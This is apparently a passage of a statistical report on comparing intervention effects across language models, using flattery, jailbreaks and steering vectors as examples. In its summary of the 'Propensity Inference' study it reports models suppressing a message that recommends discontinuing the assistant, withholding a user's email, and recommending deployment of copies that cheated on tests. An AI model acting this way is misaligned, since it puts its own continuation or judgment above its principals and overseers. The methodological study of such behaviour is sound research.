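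Under WHO's limits, laboratories skip the correction when fewer than 5% of the control mosquitoes die, and discard the test when more than 20% do. Much AI research works far outside that range. Domingues and colleagues, for example, normalise effects on deception from baselines of 46% or more. The comparison is imperfect, since many deaths among control mosquitoes suggest a badly run test, while a high rate of deception may be typical of the model. Even so, the long record of using Abbott's formula comes mainly from low baselines.

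*Mindel C. Sheps* (Huitfeldt, 2023) traces the later history. In 1939 the entomologist C. I. Bliss extended Abbott's formula to treatments that make an outcome rarer. Mindel Sheps, a physician and biostatistician, reached the same pair of formulas in a 1958 article, *Shall We Count the Living or the Dead?* Sheps argued that doctors should measure a harmful treatment's effect as a share of the people who would otherwise have survived, and a beneficial treatment's effect as a share of those who would otherwise have died. Cheng derived the same formulas as a measure of how strongly people judge one thing to cause another. Baker and Jackson wanted a measure that patients could understand, and named theirs the generalised relative risk reduction.

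In the table, the formulas use this report's symbols, and some authors give decreases a positive sign.

| Measure | Field | Increase | Decrease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abbott's formula, 1925 | Entomology | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | Not covered |
| Sheps's measures, 1958 | Medicine | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | (p0 − p1)/p0 |
| Cheng's causal power, 1997 | Psychology | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | (p0 − p1)/p0 |
| Hake's normalised gain, 1998 | Physics education | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) |
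| Marx and Cummings's normalised change, 2007 | Physics education | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | (p1 − p0)/p0 |
| Switch relative risk, 2007 | Biostatistics | p0/p1 | (1 − p0)/(1 − p1) |
| Baker and Jackson's generalised relative risk reduction, 2018 | Medical statistics | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) | (p1 − p0)/p0 |

The switch relative risk does not quite match Sheps's measure, although Huitfeldt describes it as choosing between the two risk ratios in the way Sheps recommended. The formulas in the table come from van der Laan, Hubbard and Jewell (2004), *Estimation of Treatment Effects in Randomized Trials with Noncompliance*, a working paper that became a journal article in 2007. For an increase, the formula is the baseline rate divided by the treated rate. Model A's value is therefore 10/46, or 0.22, whereas its survival ratio is 0.6. The two measures agree only if the treated and untreated conditions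 trade places, which is possible under the working paper because researchers can choose which condition counts as the baseline.

Huitfeldt takes the repeated discoveries as a sign that Sheps's ideas are an "attractor in idea space". Hake's normalised gain, which Huitfeldt does not mention, is another example from a different field. But people could keep inventing the formula just because dividing the actual change by the largest possible change is an obvious thing to try. Sheps and Cheng give a better argument for the formula by connecting it to how a treatment acts on individual cases.

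## When the share does not depend on the baseline

The same sentence had a normalised effect of 0.40 on models A, B and C. Whether it influenced the three models equally is a further question, and the answer depends on how the sentence acts on individual cases. Huitfeldt, Fox and colleagues (2022), in *Shall we count the living or the dead?*, work this out for medical treatments under two premises. (The paper reuses the title of Sheps's 1958 article.)

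Monotonicity means that the treatment changes outcomes in only one direction. If it raises the risk of an outcome, it never prevents that outcome, so the downward flip rate d is zero. Independence means that whether a case responds to the treatment is unrelated to whether it would show the outcome without the treatment. If both premises hold, N is the share of all cases that respond, whatever the baseline.

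### From individual cases to the formula

Huitfeldt and colleagues use the example of penicillin and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. Some patients would have a reaction within two weeks even without the drug, perhaps because of a food allergy. Penicillin is enough to set off a reaction in patients who carry a certain gene, or a different gene together with some cofactor. Huitfeldt and colleagues call such a combination of traits a switch pattern. A patient who has a switch pattern may also be one who would have a reaction without the drug.

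A prompt is responsive in the same sense if the added sentence would be enough to make the model flatter the user, whether or not something else in the prompt already does so. Let r be the share of all prompts that are responsive. With the sentence in place, the model avoids flattery only on prompts that are unresponsive and contain no other trigger. (This step needs monotonicity, because otherwise the sentence could also stop some of the flattery.) Unresponsive prompts make up 1 − r of the total, and prompts without another trigger make up 1 − p0. Under independence, the share of prompts that belong to both groups is the product:

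1 − p1 = (1 − p0)(1 − r)

Solving for r gives

r = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0) = N

Suppose 40 of every 100 prompts are responsive, independently of whether the model already flatters the user on them. Model A already flatters the user on 10 prompts, including 4 of the responsive ones, so the sentence causes flattery on the other 36 responsive prompts. Model C already flatters the user on 90 prompts, including 36 of the responsive ones, so the sentence can cause flattery on only 4 more. The raw effects are 36 and 4 percentage points, although the two models are equally responsive.

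Under monotonicity alone, N equals the upward flip rate u, which describes only the cases that lacked the behaviour at baseline. If independence also holds, u applies to all of a model's cases. Without independence, two equally responsive models can have different values of u.

### Vaccines, cigarettes and headaches

Sheps made the argument with two examples, which Huitfeldt restates in terms of individual outcomes. One is the polio vaccine. Suppose that 10 in 1,000 children would catch polio without the vaccine, but only 2 in 1,000 with it. If the vaccine never causes polio, it protects 8 of the 10 children who would otherwise have caught it, or 80%. It also raises the number of children without polio from 990 to 998, an increase of 0.8%. But that 0.8% is not a share of the 990, because the eight children the vaccine protects are not among them.

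The other example is smoking. If smoking saves nobody's life, the percentage fall in survival is the share of people who die from smoking among those who would have survived without smoking. The percentage rise in deaths has no such meaning.

In Cheng's theory of how people judge causes, the causal power of a cause is the probability that it produces its effect when it is present. Background causes act independently of it, so both can produce the effect in the same case. If the background causes produce the effect with probability p0 and the candidate cause has power r, the effect occurs with probability p0 + r − p0·r. Setting this equal to p1 and solving for r again gives N.

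*When Is a Cause the "Same"?* (Liljeholm and Cheng, 2007) tested whether people carry causal power from one situation to another. In the experiment, 25 students saw two imaginary studies of allergy medicines that might cause headaches. In one study, medicine A raised the share of patients with a headache from two thirds to eleven twelfths. In the other, patients took medicines A and B together, and the share rose from zero to three quarters. The raw effect was three times as large in the study with both medicines, but N was 0.75 in each. 18 of the 25 students answered no when asked whether medicine B causes headaches. Another 25 students saw two studies with equal raw effects and different values of N, and only 5 answered no.

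These results are about how students reason, so they are weak evidence about how drugs or prompts work. But Liljeholm and Cheng also object on logical grounds to treating the raw effect as the constant. Suppose a medicine gives headaches to 6 of 24 patients when nobody has one at the start. If 16 of the 24 already have headaches and the medicine acts with the same probability, it should affect about four of those 16 and two of the other eight, which adds only two headaches. To add six again, the medicine would have to act selectively on patients who don't already have a headache, so its influence would depend on the background causes.

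### A little backsliding near the ceiling

Monotonicity is a strong premise, and small departures from it can matter a great deal. Dividing the raw effect, (1 − p0)u − p0·d, by the headroom gives the one-sided N when some cases flip backwards:

N = u − d·p0/(1 − p0)

The fraction p0/(1 − p0) is the ratio of cases with the behaviour at baseline to cases without it. It is 1/9 at a baseline of 10% and 9 at a baseline of 90%, so the same downward flip rate counts 81 times as much at the higher baseline. The table shows what happens when the intervention turns the behaviour on in 40% of the cases that lacked it and off in 5% of the cases that had it.

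| Baseline rate | Turned on (points) | Turned off (points) | Raw effect (points) | One-sided N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 36 | 0.5 | +35.5 | 0.39 |
| 50% | 20 | 2.5 | +17.5 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 8 | 4 | +4 | 0.20 |
| 90% | 4 | 4.5 | −0.5 | −0.05 |

At a baseline of 90%, the intervention lowers the rate by only half a point. The two-sided form doesn't help, since it divides that fall by 90 and gives −0.006. A researcher who saw only the rates would conclude that the intervention does almost nothing to this model, although it still turns on the behaviour in 40% of the cases that lacked it.

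Huitfeldt and colleagues expect N to stay roughly stable if very few people have the opposite response to the drug. This is reasonable for rare side effects, since a downward flip rate of 5% lowers N by only 0.0005 when the baseline is 1%. Their expectation is less reassuring for research on language models, where the behaviour is often common before the intervention.

Language models also seem to break the premise often. In the anchoring study, a wrong label led the judge model to correct some of its answers and spoil others. There is more evidence from steering vectors. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) introduced the term "anti-steerable" for inputs on which a steering vector pushes the model away from the intended behaviour. In many of the datasets, almost half of the inputs were anti-steerable.

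*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found the same problem with vectors made from several types of prompt. Every type moved the model in the intended direction on average, yet 29% to 43% of the samples moved in the opposite direction. The outcome was the logit difference, the gap between the model's scores for an answer that shows the behaviour and one that does not. A researcher can read these scores from the model without sampling an answer, so random sampling doesn't explain the reversals. These percentages are not downward flip rates, because a small change in the gap may not change the answer.

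Monotonicity fails more badly for some behaviours than for others. To build a steering vector, researchers compare the model's activations on pairs of prompts that differ in the behaviour. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) found that vectors work better, with fewer anti-steerable samples, when the differences in activations point in similar directions across pairs. Researchers can therefore get some warning from the training pairs that a vector may work poorly before they test it.

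### When the easy cases are already used up

Independence can fail even if the added sentence never prevents flattery. Suppose that, for each of two models, 40 out of 100 prompts are borderline, meaning that the model flatters the user only if the sentence is added. The sentence makes no difference on the other 60, where the model either always flatters the user or never does.

| Prompts out of 100 | Model F | Model G |
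|---|---|---|
| Flattery at baseline, firm | 20 | 20 |
| Flattery at baseline, borderline | 0 | 30 |
| No flattery at baseline, borderline | 40 | 10 |
| No flattery at baseline, firm | 40 | 40 |
| Baseline rate | 20% | 50% |
| Treated rate | 60% | 60% |
| N | 40/80 = 0.50 | 10/50 = 0.20 |

Both models are responsive on 40% of prompts, and independence would give each an N of 0.40. But model G already flatters the user on 30 of its borderline prompts, so the sentence has few of them left to change, while in model F it can still change all of them. N is therefore too high for F and too low for G, and the sentence looks two and a half times as strong in F. An intervention that shifts an underlying tendency by a fixed amount can easily produce this pattern, because the prompts nearest the threshold cross it first.

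The medical equivalent is a patient prone to allergic reactions in general, who is more likely to have a reaction without penicillin and more likely to react to penicillin. Huitfeldt and colleagues suggest comparing patients with similar markers of general susceptibility. For a language model, one could compare results within each type of request, for instance by separating questions about the user's writing from questions about their politics.

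Predictions can depend heavily on this premise, as a side effect of the Pfizer Covid-19 vaccine illustrates. A nationwide Israeli study by Barda and colleagues reported that vaccination multiplied the risk of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, by 3.2. A doctor who applied that ratio to a patient with a baseline risk of 1% would predict a risk of 3.2% after vaccination. Expressed as N, the study's result is 0.000027, which gives a predicted risk of 1.0027% for the same patient.

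Huitfeldt and colleagues find the lower figure much more realistic because it fits the idea that a tiny share of people have a trait that makes them vulnerable to the vaccine. They accept that this trait may be more common in people who are already at high risk, and recommend checking how much this would change the prediction. The same caution applies to using one model's N to predict the effect on another.

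### What the two rates can establish

Even without either premise, the baseline and treated rates put limits on the flip rates. Every case that the intervention turns on shows the behaviour afterwards, so the share of cases turned on cannot exceed p1. Nor can it exceed 1 − p0, the share of cases that lacked the behaviour to begin with. It must also be at least p1 − p0, or the rate could not have risen that far. Dividing these limits by 1 − p0 gives the range for the upward flip rate, where N is the one-sided value:

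max(0, N) ≤ u ≤ min(1, p1/(1 − p0))

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, derived these bounds and showed that the rates alone cannot narrow them. Applying the same reasoning to the cases that had the behaviour gives the range for the downward flip rate:

max(0, (p0 − p1)/p0) ≤ d ≤ min(1, (1 − p1)/p0)

| | N | Upward flip rate u | Downward flip rate d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (10% to 46%) | 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.51 | 0 to 1 |
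| Model B (50% to 70%) | 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 0 to 0.60 |
| Model C (90% to 94%) | 0.40 | 0.40 to 1 | 0 to 0.07 |
| GLM-5.1, physics prompt (25.9% to 57.4%) | 0.43 | 0.43 to 0.77 | 0 to 1 |

For an increase, N is a lower limit on the upward flip rate, so the sentence turned on flattery in at least 40% of the cases where each model had avoided it. In model A the true figure is at most 51%, because the model had flattered in few cases at baseline and few could flip backward. Model C had flattered in many cases at baseline. The sentence can have stopped flattery in at most 7% of them, but if it stopped that many, the upward flip rate would be 100%. The rates alone therefore cannot rule out that the sentence is much more effective on C than on A.

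Judea Pearl calls the upward flip rate the probability of sufficiency, which is the chance that a case with neither the treatment nor the outcome would have had the outcome if treated. For example, it is the chance that a non-smoker without cancer would have developed cancer if they had smoked. Tian and Pearl show that this probability equals N if the treatment is monotone and nothing else influences both who gets treated and who has the outcome.

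This equality doesn't require independence, because the probability of sufficiency concerns only cases that lack the outcome. In the example of the used-up prompts, 0.50 and 0.20 are the correct probabilities of sufficiency for models F and G, and are misleading only as measures of how responsive each model is overall.

### Checking the premises prompt by prompt

A researcher who can rerun the same prompts with and without the intervention gets more information than two overall rates provide. But some outcomes will change between runs by chance, as in Vickers's coin game. If a model flatters the user half the time on a prompt, half of the paired runs will differ even when the intervention has no effect.

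In *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Watson and Beckers (2026) study causes whose outcomes stay random even when every relevant factor is fixed. They show that ordinary monotonicity, which rules out every backward flip, is then very demanding. It holds only if each prompt has either a 0% chance of flattery without the sentence or a 100% chance with it. They propose a weaker premise, stochastic monotonicity, which requires only that the treatment does not lower the probability of the outcome in any case.

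Under the weaker premise, N is again only a lower limit on the upward flip rate. For model B, the formula gives a range of 0.40 to about 0.78 for that rate. Part of that range comes from answers that would have changed on a second draw anyway, so a high flip rate doesn't necessarily mean the intervention is strong.

Comparing each prompt's probabilities, estimated from repeated runs, is therefore better than comparing single answers. A prompt on which the behaviour becomes less likely violates stochastic monotonicity. With only ten runs per condition, chance produces many false alarms. If the true rate on a prompt is 50% in both conditions, the intervention will appear to lower it about 41% of the time. The researcher can use one batch of runs to find suspicious prompts, then retest them with a new batch.

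Independence is harder to check, because if a model already flatters the user on a prompt, nobody can observe whether the added sentence would have caused the flattery without the existing trigger. But researchers can test it indirectly by sorting one model's prompts into groups by baseline rate, then using new runs to calculate N in each group. If the sentence acts independently of the existing triggers and is equally influential in every group, N should be similar across the groups.

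Liljeholm and Cheng use this logic when they write that the assumption of independence "provides a criterion for its own demise". If a cause's power changes from one context to another, that is a sign that the cause interacts with something in the background. The test can miss failures of independence that cancel out, but it needs only one model, so differences between models cannot distort the result.

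### Do premises made for drugs suit language models?

The argument so far covers treatments that are enough to produce an outcome in some cases. Huitfeldt lists four possible patterns of action for a treatment. Each has its own share that stays the same across baselines, provided that the pattern is the only one at work, is equally common in each group and is independent of the baseline.

| Switch pattern | How the treatment works in cases with the pattern | Stable share |
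|---|---|---|
| Sufficient-causal | The treatment is enough to produce the outcome | (p1 − p0)/(1 − p0) |
| Sufficient-preventive | The treatment is enough to prevent the outcome | (p0 − p1)/p0 |
| Necessary-causal | The outcome cannot occur without the treatment | (p1 − p0)/p1 |
| Necessary-preventive | The outcome always occurs without the treatment | (p0 − p1)/(1 − p1) |

The two-sided N matches the two sufficient patterns, except for the sign of a decrease. Huitfeldt suggests that evolution made these patterns more common in medicine. Our ancestors never took penicillin, so a gene that causes a reaction to it did them no harm and could survive in part of the population. A necessary-causal gene would prevent every allergic reaction in people who do not take penicillin. Such a gene would have been so useful that everyone would have it by now, so it could not explain why patients respond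 differently.

Language models have no such history, and their training may favour the necessary-causal pattern instead. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests under ordinary conditions, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. If the training would otherwise have blocked a harmful answer, the jailbreak is necessary for that answer to occur.

Suppose that safety training blocks three quarters of the harmful answers that each of two models would otherwise give, and a jailbreak completely disables this safeguard. The first model goes from 5% to 20% harmful answers, and the second from 20% to 80%. N is 0.16 for the first and 0.75 for the second, although the safeguard was equally effective in both. Dividing each increase by the treated rate gives 0.75 for both models. The normalised effect is therefore the wrong share to compare when an intervention works by removing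 a safeguard.

A system prompt may not fit any of the four patterns. An instruction can slightly change the probability of every answer a model gives, unlike a drug allergy, which depends on a few traits that a patient either has or lacks. This difference and the results on steering vectors make it unlikely that the two premises hold exactly for most interventions on language models.

Cheng's theory met a similar objection in psychology. Luhmann and Ahn (2005), in *The Meaning and Computation of Causal Power*, argued that its assumptions are unrealistic and that people should withhold judgment whenever an assumption fails. Cheng and Novick (2005), in *Constraints and Nonconstraints in Causal Learning*, replied that a cause with the same power everywhere is an ideal to aim for, and that an estimate can be useful without reaching it.

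Huitfeldt and colleagues defend the measure in much the same way. N has a known meaning under stated premises, so a difference in N between two groups points to particular explanations. If N is 0.40 in one language model and 0.10 in another, the second model may be less responsive, the intervention may be backfiring on some prompts, or the second model's borderline prompts may already produce the outcome at baseline. Researchers can look for backfiring by rerunning individual prompts, and can check the baseline explanation by comparing groups of prompts. If they suspect that the intervention removes a safeguard, they can check whether (p1 − p0)/p1 varies less across models than N does.

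This is a good reason to start an investigation with N, but a weaker reason to treat equal values of N as proof of equal influence. In Cheng and Novick's reply, if a cause interacts with background factors, its measured power carries over to a new context only when those factors are equally common there. Two random samples of prompts given to the same model should meet that condition. Two models from different companies may well not, since they differ in their training data, safety training and probably much else that determines how they respond to an added sentence.

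## Odds ratios and the other scales

The same sentence had a normalised effect of 0.40 on models A, B and C, but it multiplied their odds of flattery by very different numbers: about 7.7 for A, 2.3 for B and 1.7 for C. The odds of a behaviour are the share of cases with it divided by the share without it. Model A's odds rose from 10/90 to 46/54, and the odds ratio divides the new odds by the old:

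OR = [p1/(1 − p1)] ÷ [p0/(1 − p0)]

Odds ratios are the main alternative to N, and the choice between them can change which model an intervention seems to affect most. An odds ratio of 1 means the rate did not change.

### A large study that uses odds

*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi et al.) examines what makes models take actions that people would disapprove of. In one test environment, an assistant picks out important messages for a chief executive and can suppress one that recommends discontinuing the assistant. In another, a user asks for an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and the assistant can fail to send it.

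The researchers varied 12 factors. Six are strategic, meaning they affect whether misbehaviour would serve a model's goals. These include a threat to replace the model and a conflict between its goal and the company's. The other six include the date, the amount of irrelevant material and instructions to act independently. The researchers chose a random value for every factor in each run and collected 628,653 runs.

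They then fitted a logistic regression, which adds up contributions to the logarithm of the odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = b + c1 + c2 + … + c12

Here b is the starting level, and each c is the contribution of one factor at its current value. Changing a factor adds a fixed amount to the log odds, which multiplies the odds by a fixed number. The pooled analysis lets b vary between model-environment pairs but keeps the c's the same, so it assumes that changing a factor multiplies the odds by the same number whatever the starting level.

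Those levels differed about as much as they could. In one environment the model reviews records of its own copies cheating on tests and can recommend deployment anyway. Llama 3.3 70B did so in 7,107 of 7,118 runs and Claude Opus 4.5 in none of 313. (Many models had failed to read all the records, so not every such recommendation was deliberate.)

A rise from 0% to any other rate has an infinite odds ratio. The regression avoids this problem by starting from a prior, a range of plausible values that the data then narrow. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, which presents the framework behind the analysis, says the framework can handle tasks that a model always or never solves. But when there is little misbehaviour to analyse, the estimates mostly reflect the prior. Järviniemi and colleagues left six of the 23 models out of one comparison for this reason.

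The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a conflict over that goal, telling the model not to act against people's wishes, and telling it how independently to act. Strategic factors accounted for slightly more than half of the variation that the 12 factors explained, and for between 30% and 70% of it in most models. This share showed no clear trend as models became more capable.

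More capable models seemed more sensitive to goal conflicts. Much of that trend came from the chip purchase, where the most recent Claude models almost never withheld the email unless there was a conflict. They often asked the user for clarification first, which is fairly benign. Whether misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference, and Järviniemi and colleagues take this as some evidence that models are not strongly driven by consequences.

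### Four changes that count as equal

The study's argument for odds ratios rests on four changes in a rate, each roughly doubling the odds. The table adds the share of the headroom each change covers.

| Change in the rate | Raw effect (points) | Percentage change | Odds ratio | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% to 2% | 1 | 100% | 2.0 | 1% |
| 5% to 10% | 5 | 100% | 2.1 | 5% |
| 33% to 50% | 17 | 52% | 2.0 | 25% |
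| 96% to 98% | 2 | 2% | 2.0 | 50% |

Järviniemi and colleagues call it desirable that these changes come out about equal. This is a preference, and someone who thinks in terms of headroom could just as well object that the last change is 50 times as large as the first. The study also describes an odds ratio of 2 as loosely a doubling of the rate, which is true only for rare behaviours. In the last row of the table, the odds double while the rate rises by a fiftieth.

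The odds ratio is closely related to the other measures. Rearranging its formula gives

OR = (p1/p0) ÷ [(1 − p1)/(1 − p0)]

which is the ratio of the two rates divided by the survival ratio. The survival ratio is 0.6 in all three flattery models, so their odds ratios are 4.6/0.6, 1.4/0.6 and 1.04/0.6. All of the difference between them comes from the percentage change in flattery, which is largest where flattery started out rare.

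An intervention with a real effect cannot have both a constant odds ratio and a constant N. If the odds ratio is always k, the normalised effect of an increase is

N = p0(k − 1) / [1 + p0(k − 1)]

With k = 2, this is p0/(1 + p0), which rises from almost zero at a low baseline to almost one half at a high one. A researcher who believes the odds ratio is constant across models should therefore expect N to be larger in models that already show the behaviour often.

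### A hidden score and a threshold

An argument from mechanism supports odds better than the four examples do. Suppose each prompt has a hidden score for how strongly it invites flattery, and the model flatters whenever the score exceeds a threshold. The added sentence raises every score by the same amount. Prompts that were just below the threshold now cross it, while those far below remain under it.

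If the scores follow a normal distribution, an increase of half a standard deviation has these effects:

| Baseline rate | Treated rate | Raw effect (points) | N | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 12 | 0.13 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 69% | 19 | 0.38 | 2.2 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 | 0.63 | 2.9 |

The raw effect is largest at middling baselines, where the threshold runs through the thickest part of the distribution, while N rises steadily with the baseline. At a baseline of 90%, the prompts still without flattery are in the thin tail, mostly close to the threshold, so a small push takes most of them across. At a baseline of 10%, many of the prompts without flattery are far from the threshold, so the same push takes a smaller share across. Independence fails here because that share depends on the baseline.

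The odds ratio changes much less than N, but it isn't constant. It would be constant if the scores followed a logistic distribution, which has nearly the same bell shape with slightly heavier tails. The log odds would then be proportional to the distance between the average score and the threshold, so a fixed shift would always add the same amount to them.

If this mechanism is right, the equal values of N in the flattery example are a coincidence. With normally distributed scores, the sentence moved model A by 1.18 standard deviations, B by 0.52 and C by 0.27, so it influenced A more than four times as much as C.

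In some experiments on language models, the hidden score is a real quantity in the model. When a model picks one of two answer tokens at the standard temperature of 1, the log odds of its choice equal the gap between the scores it assigns to them. A steering vector that widened this gap by the same amount on every prompt would multiply the odds by a constant factor. A judge's verdict on a long free-form reply doesn't depend on a single gap like this, so the mechanism is more speculative there.

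### Why odds ratios do not average over groups

Even if an intervention has the same odds ratio in every group, the odds ratio for the groups combined can be quite different. Colnet and colleagues give an artificial example of 2,200 people, half of whom receive a treatment.

| | Outcome without treatment | Outcome with treatment | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 20 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 6.0 |
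| Men | 6 of 1,000 | 35 of 1,000 | 6.0 |
| Everyone | 26 of 1,100 | 95 of 1,100 | 3.9 |

(Colnet and colleagues give the reciprocals, which are about 0.167 in each group and 0.26 overall.) The overall odds ratio differs from the one in each group because odds are a curved function of the rate, so averaging the rates and then converting to odds gives a different answer from converting first and then averaging. The difference does not come from comparing unlike groups, because the treated and untreated groups contain the same mix of men and women.

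The raw effect averages correctly across groups, as the blood pressure example showed. The normalised effect does too if the weights are each group's share of the headroom. No weights work for the odds ratios in this example, because any weighted average of 6.0 and 6.0 is 6.0, not 3.9.

Pooling prompts with different baselines can also make the overall odds ratio smaller than the odds ratio on each prompt. Suppose a model flatters the user 10% of the time on half of its prompts and 90% on the other half, and an intervention multiplies the odds by 4 on every prompt. The rates rise to 31% and 97%, so the overall rate goes from 50% to 64%, an odds ratio of 1.8. If a second model starts at 50% on every prompt, the same fourfold increase in odds takes it to 80%, and its overall odds ratio is 4. Anyone comparing the overall odds ratios would conclude that the intervention worked far better on the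 second model.

An odds ratio from a regression therefore depends on what else is in the regression. If the regression leaves out something that makes some prompts much riskier than others, the odds ratios for the remaining factors tend to shrink towards 1. This matters for *Propensity Inference*, whose 12 factors do not cover everything that affected the models. Details specific to one environment, such as whether a security alert sounded theatrical, also had large effects. On a small selection of model and environment pairs, a regression that included such details accounted for about half of the predictable variation on average. In many cases, the standard regression accounted for much less.

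### Percentage changes and Cohen's d

The percentage change from baseline remains common in research on language models, and it gives great weight to low baselines. Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt2Skill*, tested "skills", which are text files of instructions that a model reads before a task. They gave the small model Qwen3-8B a skill that someone else had published and measured its scores on four benchmarks:

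| Benchmark | Without the skill | With the skill | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 43.1% | 49.6% | +15% |
| Reading comprehension | 73.8% | 65.7% | −11% |
| Competition mathematics | 20.8% | 12.8% | −38% |
| Spreadsheets | 4.4% | 8.5% | +93% |

Ni and colleagues report an average improvement of 14.7%, although the average score fell from 35.5% to 34.2%. A four-point gain on spreadsheets outweighed eight-point losses on both reading and mathematics because the spreadsheet score started very low.

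Cohen's d, the change divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is the usual measure in psychology and education. When each response is scored 0 or 1, d is 0.88 for model A, 0.42 for B and 0.15 for C. The models rank in the same order by odds ratio.

A weakness of d is that the standard deviation depends on how the researcher scores the responses. Suppose model B has a 50% chance of flattery on every prompt, and the sentence raises it to 70%. Scoring one response per prompt gives a d of 0.42. Averaging 25 responses per prompt before calculating the standard deviation divides the standard deviation by five and raises d to 2.1, although the sentence's effect is the same. Two laboratories can compare their values of d only if they used similar prompts and the same number of responses per prompt.

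### The case for the logit and the case for the difference

Statisticians have argued about these scales for decades, mostly over medical trials. The biostatistician Frank Harrell, a firm defender of odds ratios, argues in *Assessing Heterogeneity of Treatment Effect* (2019) that a scale is suitable for comparing patients only if the effect could in principle be the same for all of them. A treatment cannot lower a 2% risk of death by four percentage points, and no factor can double a risk that is already above 50%. But odds can double at any baseline, because the logit (the logarithm of the odds) has no floor or ceiling.

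Harrell also points out that swapping the event and the non-event turns an odds ratio into its reciprocal but changes a risk ratio arbitrarily.

These are good arguments against raw effects and percentage increases, but not against the two-sided N. A model at any baseline can cover 40% of its remaining room, and recoding the behaviour changes only the sign of N. Harrell's case for odds ratios over N therefore has to rest on evidence that odds ratios vary less in practice.

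Some of that evidence comes from GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving drugs in 40,830 heart attack patients, of whom 7% died within 30 days. Harrell fitted a logistic regression to the deaths, then allowed the drugs' effects to depend on every baseline characteristic, such as age, blood pressure and previous heart attacks. This improved the fit no more than expected by chance (p = 0.68). Across patients, the estimated odds ratios for t-PA against streptokinase varied very little, while the estimated risk differences and risk ratios varied widely.

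I find the test more persuasive than the narrow band. To make the individual estimates, Harrell used a penalty that shrank the 20 interaction terms to the equivalent of about one. The odds ratios can therefore barely vary, and when the odds ratio is nearly constant, the other measures have to change with baseline risk. With a constant odds ratio of 0.81, for example, the drug cuts the risk of death by 19% in a patient with a 1% risk and by 10% in a patient with a 50% risk. A fair comparison would also fit a regression with a constant percentage reduction in risk, which Harrell did not do.

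Harrell adds that odds ratios look impressively constant across types of patient in medical journals' charts of subgroup results. This is an experienced statistician's impression, and a count of trials would make it more useful. Many trials could not distinguish between the candidate scales anyway, because the two-sided N and the odds ratio nearly coincide when a treatment makes an already rare outcome rarer. In the blood pressure example, the two-sided N was identical in both risk groups and the odds ratios were nearly identical.

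Colnet and colleagues defend the raw effect, which they call the risk difference. They write each group's treated outcome as a baseline plus an effect, b + m. The risk difference is m in each group and the average of m in the whole population, so neither depends on the baseline. If the treatment instead multiplies the baseline, the risk ratio in each group still doesn't depend on the baseline, but the ratio for the whole population gives more weight to groups with high baselines. They prove that among measures that average properly over groups, only the risk difference (or a rescaled version of it) separates the effect from the baseline both within groups and in the whole population for every pattern of effects.

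To apply a trial's risk difference to a different population, a researcher needs to adjust only for traits that change the effect and are more or less common in that population. With the other measures, they generally also need to adjust for traits that affect only the baseline.

The theorem is weaker for rates, as Colnet and colleagues acknowledge. An effect of +30 points is possible only at baselines up to 70%. Their own counterexample, borrowed from Huitfeldt, is Russian roulette. Imagine a trial that forces some people to play once and records all deaths over 28 days. The game kills one sixth of the people who would otherwise have survived:

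| Deaths without the game | Deaths with the game | Raw effect (points) | N | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 25% | 15 | 1/6 | 3.0 |
| 50% | 58.3% | 8.3 | 1/6 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 91.7% | 1.7 | 1/6 | 1.2 |

Only N shows that the revolver is equally dangerous to everyone. For treatments that act in one direction, Colnet and colleagues give the same advice as Sheps.

They also prove, more generally, that each of these measures has some mechanism under which it captures the treatment's effect in each group exactly. For the odds ratio, that mechanism is the logistic model. The choice between the scales therefore depends on how the intervention works and can't be made by mathematics alone.

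### Sixty-two physics courses

Physics teachers have the longest record of testing N against data. Hake collected results from 62 introductory courses with 6,542 students, who took a test of basic mechanics before and after the course. Class averages on the first test ranged from 18% to 71%. In the 14 courses with traditional lectures, the average normalised gain was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.04. In the 48 courses where students discussed and worked through problems in class, it was 0.48, with a standard deviation of 0.14.

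Hake argued for the normalised gain, N, because it barely correlated with the starting score (+0.02), while the raw gain correlated at −0.49 and the final score at +0.55. If N was flat across starting scores, the odds ratio cannot have been. A normalised gain of 0.23 multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 2.7 for a class that starts at 18%, but by only 1.4 for a class that starts at 71%.

The results by type of institution also favour N over the odds ratio. Average starting scores were lowest at high schools (28%) and highest at universities (48%). In the interactive courses, the average normalised gain was 0.55 at high schools and 0.45 at universities, or 0.53 without six university courses that Hake thought had been badly run. If interactive teaching had multiplied the odds by the same factor at both, the university gain would have been about 0.68.

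This evidence has two weaknesses. Hake asked for data in talks and on mailing lists, which he admits favoured courses with high gains. A correlation of zero across courses may also result from opposing influences cancelling out, such as abler students in some courses and better teaching in others.

Later studies did find a correlation. Coletta and Phillips (2005), in *Interpreting FCI scores*, found that in interactive courses at three of four universities, students with higher starting scores had significantly higher normalised gains. Nissen, Talbot and colleagues (2016), in *A comparison of normalized gain and Cohen's d for analyzing gains*, analysed 4,551 students in 89 science and mathematics courses and concluded that N is biased in favour of groups that start high. They worried about fairness because an earlier study by Willoughby and Metz had found that men learned more than women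 only when it measured learning by normalised g
ains. Marx and Cummings, however, had reported a bias in favour of low starters when the gain is calculated student by student.

A positive correlation doesn't necessarily mean that the scale is wrong, because students who reason well may both know more at the start and learn more of what remains. Coletta, Phillips and Steinert (2007), in *Interpreting Force Concept Inventory Scores*, advise accounting for such differences when comparing classes, using either a reasoning test or SAT scores. Cohen's d is also a doubtful standard for judging N because, as Nissen and colleagues note, it assumes normally distributed scores with equal spread, and test scores near a floor or ceiling often violate this assumption.

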